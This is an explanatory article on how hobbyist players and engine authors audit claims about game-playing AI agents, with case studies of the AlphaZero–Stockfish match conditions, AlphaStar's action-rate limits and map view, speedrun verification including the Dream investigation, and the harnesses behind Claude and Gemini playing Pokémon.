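# Hobbyist Expert Communities as Auditors of Claims About AI Agents

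## What players can check in a claim about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment, and researchers have often used games as environments. Programmers wrote programs that played chess and draughts in the 1950s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Laboratories have since published similar results for StarCraft, Dota 2, Pokémon and many other games, and hobbyist players are often best placed to check them. Such a check is an audit when people who did not make the claim test it against evidence they can inspect or produce.

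Games suit this kind of test because the rules are fixed, the software keeps the score, a computer can play thousands of rounds at little expense, and an agent's skill can be compared with that of many human players. Some games are also very hard. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) uses NetHack, a dungeon game with new random levels in every attempt, because a simulator can run it very fast, yet a person may need years to win once. The hobbyist Jay writes in *StarCraft bots* (2015–2016) that a player of the war game StarCraft has to form a strategy, scout for hidden information, guess the enemy's plan and direct perhaps hundreds of units, in a game that advances every 42 milliseconds.

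### The parts of a claim

Most published claims about game-playing agents have five parts: the agent, its opponent, the conditions of play, the score, and a description of how the agent plays. For example, a laboratory might announce that its new chess program scored 64 points in 100 games against a well-known rival, with one minute per move on equal hardware, and that it won by sacrificing pieces for long-term attacks. Single-player games have no opponent, so the laboratory compares the agent's result with that of a baseline human or program. Any one part of a claim can be wrong while the others are right. In the chess example, the score may be accurate but the rival badly configured, or the match may be fair but the "sacrifice" a blunder that the rival failed to exploit.

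The questions an auditor should ask about an agent depend on how it works. Many game programs use search, looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. These programs usually play better with more time or a faster computer, so a claim about their strength needs to include both the time allowed and the hardware. A policy network is a neural network that takes in the current position and assigns a probability to each possible move. It can choose moves alone or guide which moves a search examines first. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so it may first face an unfamiliar style in public. A language model needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions, and a good harness can account for much of the agent's performance.

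For the score, laboratories and chess programmers often use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players predicts their expected result. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If S is the average score per game, the difference in rating is

D = 400·log10(S/(1−S)).

If the program in the example won 40 games, drew 48 and lost 12, then S is 0.64, S/(1−S) is about 1.78, and D is 100 points. An even score gives a D of 0, and a perfect score gives no finite D because the formula divides by zero. A hundred games is a small sample. With that many draws, the 95 per cent range for S is roughly 0.575 to 0.705, which puts D between about 50 and 150. D also applies only to this pair of programs under these conditions, so a lead of 100 points at one minute per move may shrink in slower games or against another opponent.

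### Who counts as an expert community

An expert community is made up of people who know a domain from playing, commenting, keeping records or volunteer programming. Its members include some professionals, such as chess grandmasters and paid StarCraft players, and volunteers who write engines, the programs that play board games. Some communities also include university researchers.

Some members have a stake in the outcome. An engine's author, for example, may be defending a program that a laboratory has just beaten. In *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, Churchill describes an annual contest for StarCraft programs that he has organised since 2011. He also entered his own program, which came second in 2011. In *Question about moderation and ethics*, on speedrun.com, a site that keeps records for the fastest completion of games, a moderator who was also a top player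 described retiming a rival's run frame by frame. He found it almost half a second slower than claimed, which would give the record back to him. He attached video evidence and asked whether others saw a conflict of interest. He plainly had one, but anyone who doubted him could count the frames again.

Not everyone in such a community is a strong player. The volunteers who run one speedrun.com leaderboard explain in *Regarding the Board Verifiers* that verifiers have to know the game but need not be good at it, and that verifiers sometimes overlook a glitch or mistime a run.

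### Replays, engines and logs

StarCraft players work from replays, which store the players' commands so that the game can recompute the match. A viewer can remove the fog that hid the enemy, follow either side and count actions per minute. Practised viewers can also work out what a player must have known. In a 2009 professional game discussed by Jay, Horang2 hid a worker inside his opponent Light's base and started building just after Light's scout had left the spot. Neither unit could see the other, so Jay infers that Horang2 had learned the scout's timing from earlier games. Viewers can reason in the same way about a program that seems to have anticipated something.

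Watching games stops working as a safeguard against cheating when there are too many to watch. The 2010 contest that Churchill describes had about 60 games, which its organiser ran and monitored by hand. The 2011 contest had 2,340. From that year, entrants had to let the organisers publish their source code, partly because cheating is easier to find in code than in thousands of games. The definition of cheating came from StarCraft players, who don't accept some tactics that the software permits. For example, a program can issue unlimited commands, and with enough of them it can slide buildings across the map or walk ground troops over walls.

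Anyone can download and run strong engines for chess, such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, and for Go, such as KataGo. An auditor can put a published game through an engine and see whether its evaluation rises or drops sharply after the move that the laboratory praised. An auditor can also run a test match between two programs, usually by giving both the same hardware and time, starting them from a set of opening positions, playing each position twice with colours swapped, and continuing for hundreds or thousands of games. Somebody who thinks a laboratory handicapped the baseline can change the suspect setting and measure the difference in Elo. None of this helps much if the laboratory keeps its agent private, because outsiders then have only the games it chose to release. The engine's evaluation can also be wrong, especially when it is analysing a program stronger than itself.

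For NetHack, the main resource is an archive of recorded games. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), the paper that turned the game into a test for AI, reported more than five million recorded human games on one public server. Hambro and colleagues later collected about 1.5 million of them, by 48,454 players, into a dataset. Each recording shows what appeared on the player's screen, and a separate log gives details such as the character, score, greatest depth reached and cause of death. The human recordings don't include the keys that players pressed, so a viewer has to infer the commands.

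How well an agent compares with the human players in these logs depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The mean human score is 127,218 and the median is 836, because a few experts score very highly and most games end early. Hambro and colleagues compared the players with AutoAscend, the hand-written program that won a NetHack contest in 2021. By mean score, it ranked within the top 15 per cent of everyone on the server, but only within the top third once they removed people who had never got past the beginner level.

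NetHack's source code is public, and NetHackWiki's *Source code* page links to a copy that players have annotated. When an agent does something odd, players can check the code to see whether the game's rules produce that result.

### How speedrunners verify a record

Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible, usually alone and at home, so their communities have had to decide what proof to ask for. Under speedrun.com's *Moderation Rules*, volunteer moderators take the time from the video and ignore the runner's own timer, which is started and stopped by hand. Each community decides when timing starts and ends. According to a reply in *Start and end time of runs*, one board's clock starts on the first frame (about 17 milliseconds at 60 frames per second) in which the menu begins to change and stops when the words "Virus 00" appear in the corner.

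Moderators on speedrun.com normally watch a category's leading run in full and may sample lesser ones. For highly competitive records, they can also demand long footage of other attempts. Volunteers at Speed Demos Archive, an older site, follow its *Verification Guidelines* and look for skips in the video and for unofficial emulators, which are programs that imitate a games console. Speedrun.com moderators can reject a run for lack of evidence without having to show that anybody cheated, and this burden of proof would suit claims about agents as well.

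Sometimes the video looks perfect and only the luck is suspicious. In 2020 moderators examined six livestreams by Dream, a popular Minecraft player. A runner in that game needs ender pearls, which come at random from trades, and blaze rods, which enemies drop at random when killed. In the Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), the moderators counted pearls in 42 of 262 trades and rods from 211 of 305 kills. The game's files set the odds at 20 in 423 and 1 in 2, so they should have seen about 12 and 152. The chance of at least k successes in n independent trials, each with probability p, is

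P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n,i)·pⁱ·(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. For the pearls this comes to 5.65 × 10⁻¹², and for the rods to 8.79 × 10⁻¹².

Those figures exaggerate the case, since people probably looked at these streams because they were lucky. The moderators therefore imagined an investigator determined to frame Dream and corrected for each choice he could have made:

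- He could stop counting at the most damaging moment, which raises the figures to 1.22 × 10⁻¹¹ for pearls and 4.72 × 10⁻¹¹ for rods.
- He could pick any unbroken series from Dream's 11 streams. There are 66 of these, and the figure for pearls rises to 8.04 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- He could pick any of 1,000 runners, which raises it to 8.04 × 10⁻⁷. The rods needed neither of these last two corrections, because the moderators had examined them only on account of the pearls.
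- He could have tested other random events. The moderators combined the two results by a standard formula, Fisher's method, and multiplied by 90 for the possible pairs.

The result, about 1 in 7.5 trillion, is an upper limit on the chance that anyone in the community would ever have comparable luck, not the probability that Dream was innocent. The moderators also searched the game's code for a fault in its random number generation that could explain the streak and found none.

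Dream hired an anonymous astrophysicist to answer them. The statistician Andrew Gelman drew attention to the dispute on his blog, in *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), without examining it himself. Readers there found errors in the rebuttal and noted that even its own odds were between one in a million and one in ten million. Gelman suggested that Dream could do another run under controlled conditions. The moderators threw out the record, according to PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run*. The following May, Dream wrote that he had discovered he had used a forbidden modification in about six streams, according to Vice's *Huge Minecraft Streamer Dream Embroiled in Bizarre Speedrunning Scandal*.

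The same arithmetic applies when a laboratory shows the best of many runs. If a result has probability p in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in m independent attempts is 1 − (1−p)ᵐ. An auditor cannot calculate this chance unless the laboratory discloses m.

Tool-assisted speedrunning offers a stricter kind of proof. Its practitioners advance a game one frame at a time, reload whenever they make a mistake, and end up with a file of inputs. According to TASVideos, an archive of these runs, the file plays back identically every time, and a run made on a modified game will fail on an unmodified one. The site's judges need a file that plays from start to finish. *Submission #10733* (styng, 2026), a typical entry, gives the emulator and game versions, a checksum of the game file, the length (98,605 frames) and the number of re-recordings (26,499), then describes the glitches used.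 A laboratory whose agent plays an emulated game could publish the input file and the same details. Playback would confirm that the inputs produce the result, but it could not show who or what chose them.

These tools can also overturn an old record. In 2009, volunteers at Speed Demos Archive accepted a 3-minute-12-second run of the dungeon game Diablo after discussing mainly the quality of the video. *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun*, by Cecil and Brown, reports problems that a team found in 2024 when it tried to build a tool-assisted run on the same route. The title screen and the main menu came from different versions of the game. Diablo builds its levels from the date and time a game starts, so the team generated the levels for every possible starting value. None gave the sequence in the video, and the levels the team could identify came from at least 13 separate games. The runner,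 Groobo, told Cecil that he had cut only single-frame menu inputs from a shopping scene. Three such cuts would come to 0.15 seconds, but the team measured at least 1.7 seconds missing. Speed Demos Archive removed the run (staphen, AJenbo and colleagues, 2024, *Submission #9396*). Guinness World Records still listed it when PC Gamer published *Diablo speedrun sleuths proved its 15 year world record was fake*.

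### The order of the checks

An auditor can start by checking whether the match conditions were fair, because a lopsided match makes the score hard to interpret. Players challenged DeepMind's AlphaZero in chess and AlphaStar in StarCraft on this point. The auditor can then check whether the agent had hidden help, especially from a harness or from people, whether the score measures the skill in question, and whether the behaviour that the laboratory describes is a strategy, a bug or a misreading. The next questions are whether players had seen the idea before and whether the play is the agent's own work. Robustness takes the longest to test because it requires opponents who are free to look for weaknesses. Somebody then has to weigh the objections, and a laboratory that wants to hear them before publication has to organise the audit itself.

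## Were the match conditions fair? AlphaZero and AlphaStar

In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. In chess it played 100 games against Stockfish, the volunteer-written engine that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). AlphaZero won 28 and drew the other 72. A year later another DeepMind program, AlphaStar, won ten games in a row against two professional StarCraft II players. Few players doubted either score, but many questioned whether the match conditions were fair.

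### The 2017 chess match

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 one minute per move each. Stockfish had 64 threads (parallel streams of calculation) and 1 GB of memory for its hash table, which stored positions it had already analysed. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks.

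AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100, which implies a lead of 100 Elo, with a 95 per cent range of about 68 to 134. The invented match in the previous section had the same score but a wider range, because it had fewer draws. Most of AlphaZero's lead came from its games with White, in which it won 25 and drew 25, a lead of 191 Elo. With Black it won 3 and drew 47, a lead of 21 Elo.

Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and judged them by a formula that programmers had built and tuned. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 a second because it used a neural network to judge positions and guide its search. Stockfish needs memory and good time management to make the most of its speed, and the first objections to the match conditions concerned those two requirements.

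Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent Chess.com a long comment. A reader copied it into rajma420's thread *AlphaZero is a hoax.... (READ)* on the chess site Lichess. Romstad objected to the clock, the memory, the number of search threads and the age of the Stockfish version, but he didn't suggest a hoax. He expected many more draws under normal conditions, and he also thought AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it.

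### What each setting does to an engine

In an ordinary tournament, each side has a fixed amount of time for the whole game. Stockfish's developers had worked hard on code that recognises critical moments and gives them more time, but the match allowed exactly a minute per move, so that code had no effect. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) noted that Stockfish had the same minute for an obvious recapture as for a critical decision.

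Chess engines search in rounds, each deeper than the last. If Stockfish finds late in a round that its top move is worse than it looked, it may need extra time to find a replacement, and a fixed minute may run out first. Programmers on TalkChess, a computer chess forum, disagreed about how much this weakens its play. One user, Jouni, thought that fixed time badly damaged the search. In his tests, a large hash table helped more than a small one only when Stockfish could manage its own clock. Milos, in *AlphaZero Chess test*, agreed that the engine could end up playing a move it had already found to be bad. Another user, syzygy, replied that it would still play something at least as good as the best move of the previous round.

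Adam Hair then repeated Jouni's test with 3,000 games and got a different result. The larger table gained 21 to 25 Elo at one second per move, and 28 or 29 when the engine could manage its time. His results are evidence against the idea that a fixed time per move ruins the search, but they don't measure how much strength Stockfish loses with fixed time, because both sides always had the same kind of clock. Measuring that would require a match between Stockfish at one minute per move and Stockfish with 40 minutes for 40 moves, as the user Ovyron proposed.

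The complaint about memory was easier to test. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so an engine saves work by looking the position up in its hash table. Stockfish's threads also share what they find through the table. In *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, Vinvin thought 64 to 128 GB would have been more suitable than 1 GB. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, explained in the same thread that at 70 million positions a second and 10 bytes each, Stockfish writes 700 MB a second, so it overwrites a 1 GB table almost every second.

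H. G. Muller, who also writes engines, asked whether anyone had measured the effect. He estimated that an engine is hardly affected until it has overfilled the table about ten times, which would take 14 seconds here, and that it then slows down only gradually. He put the loss over a full minute at 10 to 16 Elo.

fastgm, in *AlphaZero Chess test*, ran the experiment. Stockfish 8 played itself 100 times at a minute per move, with 31 threads on each side and a table of 16 GB against one of 512 MB. The smaller table gave each thread about as much memory as Stockfish had had in DeepMind's match. The side with 16 GB won 3 games, drew 96 and lost 1, a lead of 7 Elo with a 95 per cent range of roughly −5 to +23. The two sides used about 228 hours of thinking time between them.

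Kai Laskos tested a more extreme difference, 128 MB against 1 MB, with both sides searching to the same depth. Over 1,000 games, the side with the larger table was about 11 Elo stronger, and the side with the smaller one took almost a quarter longer to reach that depth. In *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, cdani wondered whether Stockfish coped well with little memory because its developers usually tested it that way and had tuned it to suit. Both experiments suggest that Muller was closer to the truth than Linscott, although two copies of one engine draw so often that a real difference can be hard to see.

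Romstad also complained that the Stockfish version was a year old and ran on more threads than its developers had properly tested. Vinvin put the newest development version about 40 Elo ahead of Stockfish 8. When duncan (2018), in *Alphazero news*, and other TalkChess users later asked about newer versions, Matthew Lai of the AlphaZero team replied that such Elo leads come from games between very similar programs and usually shrink against other opponents.

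Stockfish also played without an opening book (a stored collection of good opening moves) or tablebases (which give perfect play once six or fewer pieces remain). According to *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" and said that Stockfish needs a book to play its best. He still expected AlphaZero to win, but by a smaller margin. Larry Kaufman, who advises the developers of the rival engine Komodo, also objected to the missing book.

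Part of this dispute is about what counts as an opening book. Vinvin argued that AlphaZero had one, because its network had learned opening knowledge from self-play. Eelco de Groot replied that recognising patterns is a normal part of how a program evaluates a position. On Vinvin's view Stockfish should have a book too, while on de Groot's neither program should. More games can't settle which view is right, so an auditor should ask for one match where Stockfish has a book and one where it doesn't.

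Forum users then argued about the combined effect of the disputed conditions. Vinvin thought that correcting the memory, clock, book and version would make Stockfish 100 Elo stronger, enough to erase AlphaZero's lead. CMCanavessi conceded that no single fault was crippling but thought that together they were. Adding up the results of separate tests doesn't give the total effect, because some settings affect each other. In Hair's games, for example, the benefit of more memory was slightly larger when the engine controlled its own clock.

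The other big complaint was about hardware. José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and chess master, told The Register for its article *Checkmate* (2017) that AlphaZero had far more processing power, whereas programs in TCEC all run on the same processor. Nakamura went further in *AlphaZero Chess*, a Chess.com collection of reactions, and said that Stockfish was in effect running on his laptop. That was wrong, because Stockfish ran on 64 threads, which few laptops have. Romstad compared the match to "apples to orangutans" because Stockfish ran on ordinary computers and AlphaZero ran on custom chips that nobody could buy.

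### The 2018 rerun

DeepMind ran a new match between AlphaZero and Stockfish early in 2018 and published the results that December. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*) reports that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) lists the other 839 as draws. This time Stockfish used its settings from the 2016 TCEC final, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

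| | 2017 match | 2018 main match |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Tablebases | none | up to six pieces |
| Opening book | none | none |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 first-generation TPUs and 44 cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
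| AlphaZero's average score | 0.64 | 0.5745 |
| Elo lead (95 per cent range) | 100 (68 to 134) | 52 (44 to 60) |

The last line follows from the formula in the previous section. AlphaZero scored 155 + 839/2 = 574.5 points, so S is 0.5745, S/(1−S) is 1.35, and D is 400·log10(1.35), or 52. The TalkChess user mwyoung, answering Nay Lin Tun (2018) in *Alphazero news*, got the same figure.

ChessBase, a chess news site, gave AlphaZero's performance in the new match as +104 Elo and concluded that the result was roughly the same as before. That can't be AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish, because a lead of 104 would require about 645 points out of 1,000. ChessBase doesn't explain its figure, but 104 is twice the actual lead of 52, and the site may have doubled the lead by accident. Some match software prints a line for each side. In fastgm's test, for example, one copy of Stockfish appears at +7 and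 the other at −7. The lead is 7, but a reader who subtracts one line from the other gets 14. ChessBase also gave the 2017 hash table as 32 MB instead of 1 GB, so its readers could easily have thought that Stockfish's memory had grown a thousandfold and made no difference.

AlphaZero's lead in fact fell by about half, and the two ranges in the table don't overlap. It is tempting to conclude that poor settings had cost Stockfish 48 points, but too many other things changed:

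- Stockfish gained memory, tablebases and control of its clock, but went from 64 threads to 44.
- AlphaZero had more time as well. In a game of 60 moves, the new limit allows an average of 3 minutes and 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also had a flexible clock and used a twentieth of its remaining time on each move.
- DeepMind had trained a new version of AlphaZero, so the network was different.
- Draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent. As Silver and colleagues note, frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess, and longer thinking time tends to produce more of them.

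Measuring the effect of Stockfish's settings would require keeping AlphaZero the same and changing one setting at a time. DeepMind ran some side matches of this kind. AlphaZero's results against a development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, just before the release of Stockfish 9, were almost identical to its results against Stockfish 8. This answered the complaint that Stockfish 8 was an old version, at least as the complaint stood in early 2018.

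Stockfish's opening book had little effect on its overall score, according to approximate percentages that a TalkChess user in *Alphazero news* read off DeepMind's graphs. When Stockfish played White, the book raised its wins from 1 to 9 per cent of games and its losses from 4 to 18 per cent, so its average score fell slightly. When it played Black, the book raised its score by about as much. DeepMind had also made AlphaZero choose some opening moves at random to avoid repeating games, and AlphaZero lost some games as a result.

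Lai explained the choice of opening book in posts reprinted in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019). He expected critics to find a bad line in any book and accuse DeepMind of picking it on purpose, so the team used a book that Stockfish had generated. The team treated games from the normal starting position as the main result, because a program forced to start elsewhere isn't quite playing chess.

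DeepMind's most useful side matches gave AlphaZero less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. These results also bear on the dispute over hardware, which is hard to settle directly. Stockfish can't use TPUs, so identical machines would have handicapped one program or the other, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two kinds of chip. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, compared a first-generation TPU to a Titan V, a graphics card on general sale. On TalkChess, Albert Silver thought AlphaZero had no real advantage in hardware, Laskos called the conditions fair, and mwyoung thought Stockfish would have needed about 100 cores to be level. Even on mwyoung's figures, AlphaZero's hardware advantage was only a little over twofold, and it had won with a tenth of the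 time.

AlphaZero looked more vulnerable in openings taken from TCEC, where it had trouble with Black (McGourty, 2018, *AlphaZero really is that good*). Laskos judged from those games and the ones with an opening book that this AlphaZero would be slightly weaker than Stockfish 10, which was new when the paper appeared.

Nobody outside DeepMind could check that, because the company never released the program. When TalkChess users asked for it, Lai said that it depended heavily on Google's systems and that the published pseudo-code was enough for others to build their own. DeepMind released 210 of the new games, 110 from the starting position and 100 from TCEC openings, but none of the games played with the book.

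Lai, posting as matthewlai, did clear up smaller points in *Alphazero news* (2018). When a user asked why AlphaZero had slowed from 80,000 positions a second to about 60,000, Lai replied that the team had taken the first figure from the starting position and the second from every move of the games. He also explained that AlphaZero had 44 processor cores only because its machine came with them, and that the programs didn't calculate during each other's turns.

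AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish 8 held up under the audit, and the players' objections led to a much better experiment. Romstad was also right to expect more draws.

### AlphaStar's ten wins

An agent's physical advantages over human opponents matter as much as the time controls. StarCraft II players give orders with a mouse and keyboard while the game keeps running, and they see only part of the map at a time. A program can win battles by clicking faster and more accurately than any human could, even if its plans are poor.

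DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), published on 24 January, announced that the agent had won two matches 5–0 the previous month, against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz of the professional team Team Liquid. DeepMind wrote that the matches had taken place "under professional match conditions".

StarCraft II has three races, and AlphaStar had learned to play only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. TLO is a Zerg professional, so he had to play Protoss, a weaker race for him. MaNa specialises in Protoss, which makes the second match the better test. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, adds that the two men faced 11 different agents in 11 games, counting one that MaNa played live on the day of the announcement. They therefore had less chance to learn about their opponent from each game, as professionals normally do in a five-game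 match.

DeepMind anticipated complaints about speed. Its graph showed the distribution of the three players' actions per minute (APM), which averaged 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map.

### How the average hid the bursts

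An agent's average APM over a whole game is a poor measure of its speed in a short battle. If an agent takes 50 extra actions in five seconds of a ten-minute game, its rate rises by 600 APM during those seconds, but its average for the game rises by only 5. If the burst wins the battle, it may also decide the game.

TLO's figures made the comparison worse. He used rapid-fire hotkeys, which registered a stream of separate actions when he held down one key, and the way he had bound other keys added more. His curve stretched so far to the right that AlphaStar's fastest moments looked ordinary. Forum readers who knew these keyboard tricks recognised the cause and preferred to compare effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out redundant clicks.

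Aleksi Pietikäinen wrote a widely read Medium essay whose title called AlphaStar's speed a "band-aid fix" for the limits of imitation learning. He argued that AlphaStar's bursts of actions in battle, which can be checked in the replays, were faster and more precise than a human player could manage, and that DeepMind's presentation had hidden them. AlphaStar had first learned from recordings of human games, and people click far more than they need to. He conjectured that a strict limit on actions would have left the agent wasting them on the same useless clicks, so DeepMind set a generous limit, and the agent later learned to use the extra actions in battles.

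On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification to the graph's caption. It explained that TLO's figures appeared higher because of his rapid-fire keys and control-group bindings, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'. DeepMind kept its conclusion about better decisions, although the clarification removed much of the support for it.

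Later that year Korzekwa went through the replays, which DeepMind had released. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had both the lower average (180 APM to 270) and the lower five-second peak (495 to 615). Korzekwa found that the peaks supported DeepMind less than they seemed to, because the players were doing different things when they reached them. MaNa reached his early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won the game, while it was moving units individually, picking out weak targets and using special abilities.

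Korzekwa also studied 15 replays of professional matches. Players often reached 550 to 600 APM over five seconds outside combat, usually by repeating one command. In combat they typically peaked at 200 to 350, and he found no clear case above 400 to 450 after excluding unnecessary clicks and orders to buildings. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and more than 500 six times. In every game it won against MaNa, its combat peak was close to 500 or higher. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

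He concluded that AlphaStar's speed was a large enough advantage to have substantially influenced the match, and that AlphaStar had probably won because of it. He acknowledged that he isn't an expert player, that he had to judge by eye what counted as combat, and that his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. He had expected the comparison to be easy but found it hard, even with a record of every command.

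### What the caps allowed

AlphaStar had limits on its actions, but the announcement didn't include them. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, gave them that week in a question session on Reddit. The agent could average at most 600 actions per minute (APM) over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. The game ignored any actions beyond these limits.

Those limits allow 50 actions in 5 seconds, 100 in 15, 160 in 30 and 300 in 60. The agent doesn't have to spread them out. If it takes 50 actions in two seconds and then waits for three, it acts at 25 actions a second, or 1,500 APM, during the burst without breaking the five-second limit. It could do this every ten seconds and still satisfy the other three limits. Six such bursts make 300 actions in a minute, so an agent with an unremarkable average could take all its actions in 12 seconds out of every 60.

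Vinyals defended the limits, saying that they came from human statistics and that his team had consulted TLO and Blizzard, the game's publisher. He also pointed out that AlphaStar had picked up some useless clicking from people, so its effective action rate was lower than its raw rate. Both points are fair, but Korzekwa's figures show the problem with basing a limit on human statistics. People reach 600 APM when they repeat a command or switch between groups, while AlphaStar could use the same allowance for precise orders in battle.

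### The camera

In the ten recorded games, AlphaStar received a list of every unit on the map that wasn't hidden by the fog of war, with exact positions and damage. A human player has to move a camera to get the same information, and can give precise orders only in the area on screen. AlphaStar could see the whole list without using actions to look around, and it could direct fights in several places at once.

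DeepMind replied that AlphaStar shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, much like TLO and MaNa. DeepMind had also trained a version that had to move a camera, and it was almost as strong on the company's internal rating as the version that didn't. But that comparison came from games against other AlphaStar agents, which may have been bad at exploiting the weaknesses that a camera creates.

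MaNa's win over the camera version in the live game doesn't by itself prove that the full view of the map decided the earlier match, though many viewers thought it did. The camera agent had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The agents TLO faced had trained for about as long as the camera version, and Korzekwa calculated from DeepMind's data that they lost 94 per cent of their training games against the agents MaNa faced in December. MaNa also found a mistake that the camera agent kept repeating, and the December agents may have had the same weakness. Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the short training mattered most, and noticed that the new agent seemed worse at handling distant parts of the map at the same time.

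### The revised limits

DeepMind changed the conditions before it tried AlphaStar on the public ladder that summer. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., Nature, October 2019) describes the new version. The agent had to view the game through a camera and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, down from 50. If it took all 22 within two seconds, its rate would be 660 actions a minute, compared with 1,500 under the old limit. Neither rate is directly comparable with a player's APM, because one agent action can combine choosing a unit, a command and a target, which the game's counter may record as three actions.

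TLO helped DeepMind set these limits. In a statement in the paper, he said that AlphaStar's control was still excellent but no longer felt superhuman, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. He was a good judge because he had lost to the earlier version. Outsiders also had replays to examine, which helps because TLO had joined the AlphaStar team by then and was an author of the paper. In games against accounts that players believed to be AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw peaks of no more than 380 APM, and those were outside combat.

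AlphaStar's ten wins in December 2018 still stand, but DeepMind's claim that speed and the view of the map had nothing to do with them does not hold up.

### Conditions to ask for

Someone who has to judge a match of this kind can ask the laboratory for the following:

- the opponent's version and every setting, with a note of whether its developers approved them beforehand
- wins, draws and losses for each side and starting position, so that others can work out the Elo difference themselves
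- at least one series in which only a disputed setting changes and the agent stays the same
- games at unequal time, if the two programs need different hardware
- for human opponents, the agent's effective actions over one second and five seconds of combat, and its fastest reactions as well as the average
- the exact limits on actions, including the length of each window and what counts as one action
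- everything the agent can see or select that a player can't
- the number of different agents that each player faced, and whether he was playing his usual race
- all the games, including those from side matches

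## What help did the language model get? Games played in public view

AlphaStar saw more of the map than its opponents, but DeepMind had built it to play StarCraft. General language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, depend on a harness for everything they see and do in a game. A long game also produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has to shorten the history as the game goes on.

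In any of its jobs, the harness can take over part of the playing from the model. Julian Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, warned that with too much help, the game hardly tests the model any more. He and a reader discussed an extreme case in the comments. In February 2017, a hand-written program called PokeBotBad finished Pokémon Red in 1 hour and 48 minutes, beating the human record without a language model. A claim that a model has finished Pokémon is therefore about the model and its harness together.

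### Where help can come from

Players who examine these runs look for several kinds of help:

- The harness can read facts such as the character's location from the game's memory and pass them on as text, so the model doesn't have to recognise them on the screen.
- It can supply a map, or colour the tiles that the character can walk on.
- It can include a navigation tool, which takes a destination and works out the steps.
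- The developer can write hints into the prompt, from general advice to the answer to a single puzzle.
- A second copy of the model can act as a critic and try to get the first one out of trouble.
- The game can stop while the model works out its next move. This hardly matters in Pokémon, which waits for human players too, but it matters a great deal in a real-time game.
- The developer can abandon a bad run and start again. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes Claude's third run at Pokémon Red, and a promising run that ended in an endless loop.
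- The developer can change the harness halfway through, after seeing where the model gets stuck.
- The model may have learned from walkthroughs in its training data.

Viewers can see some of this on a stream. For the rest they need the prompt, the code and a dated list of changes.

### Claude and Gemini in 2025

In Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures, collects eight badges and then has to beat the Elite Four and a champion. Anthropic promoted the game as a test when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran the public stream, Claude Plays Pokémon. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, liked the idea and started Gemini Plays Pokémon on 28 March.

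By mid-April Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude, using about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, publicised Gemini's progress but noted that the harnesses were different. Bradshaw then compared the harnesses part by part. Both harnesses supplied screenshots with extra markings, data from the game's memory, notes, a navigation tool and a critic. Gemini also got more detailed labels and a small text map, which helped because neither model could read the screen well.

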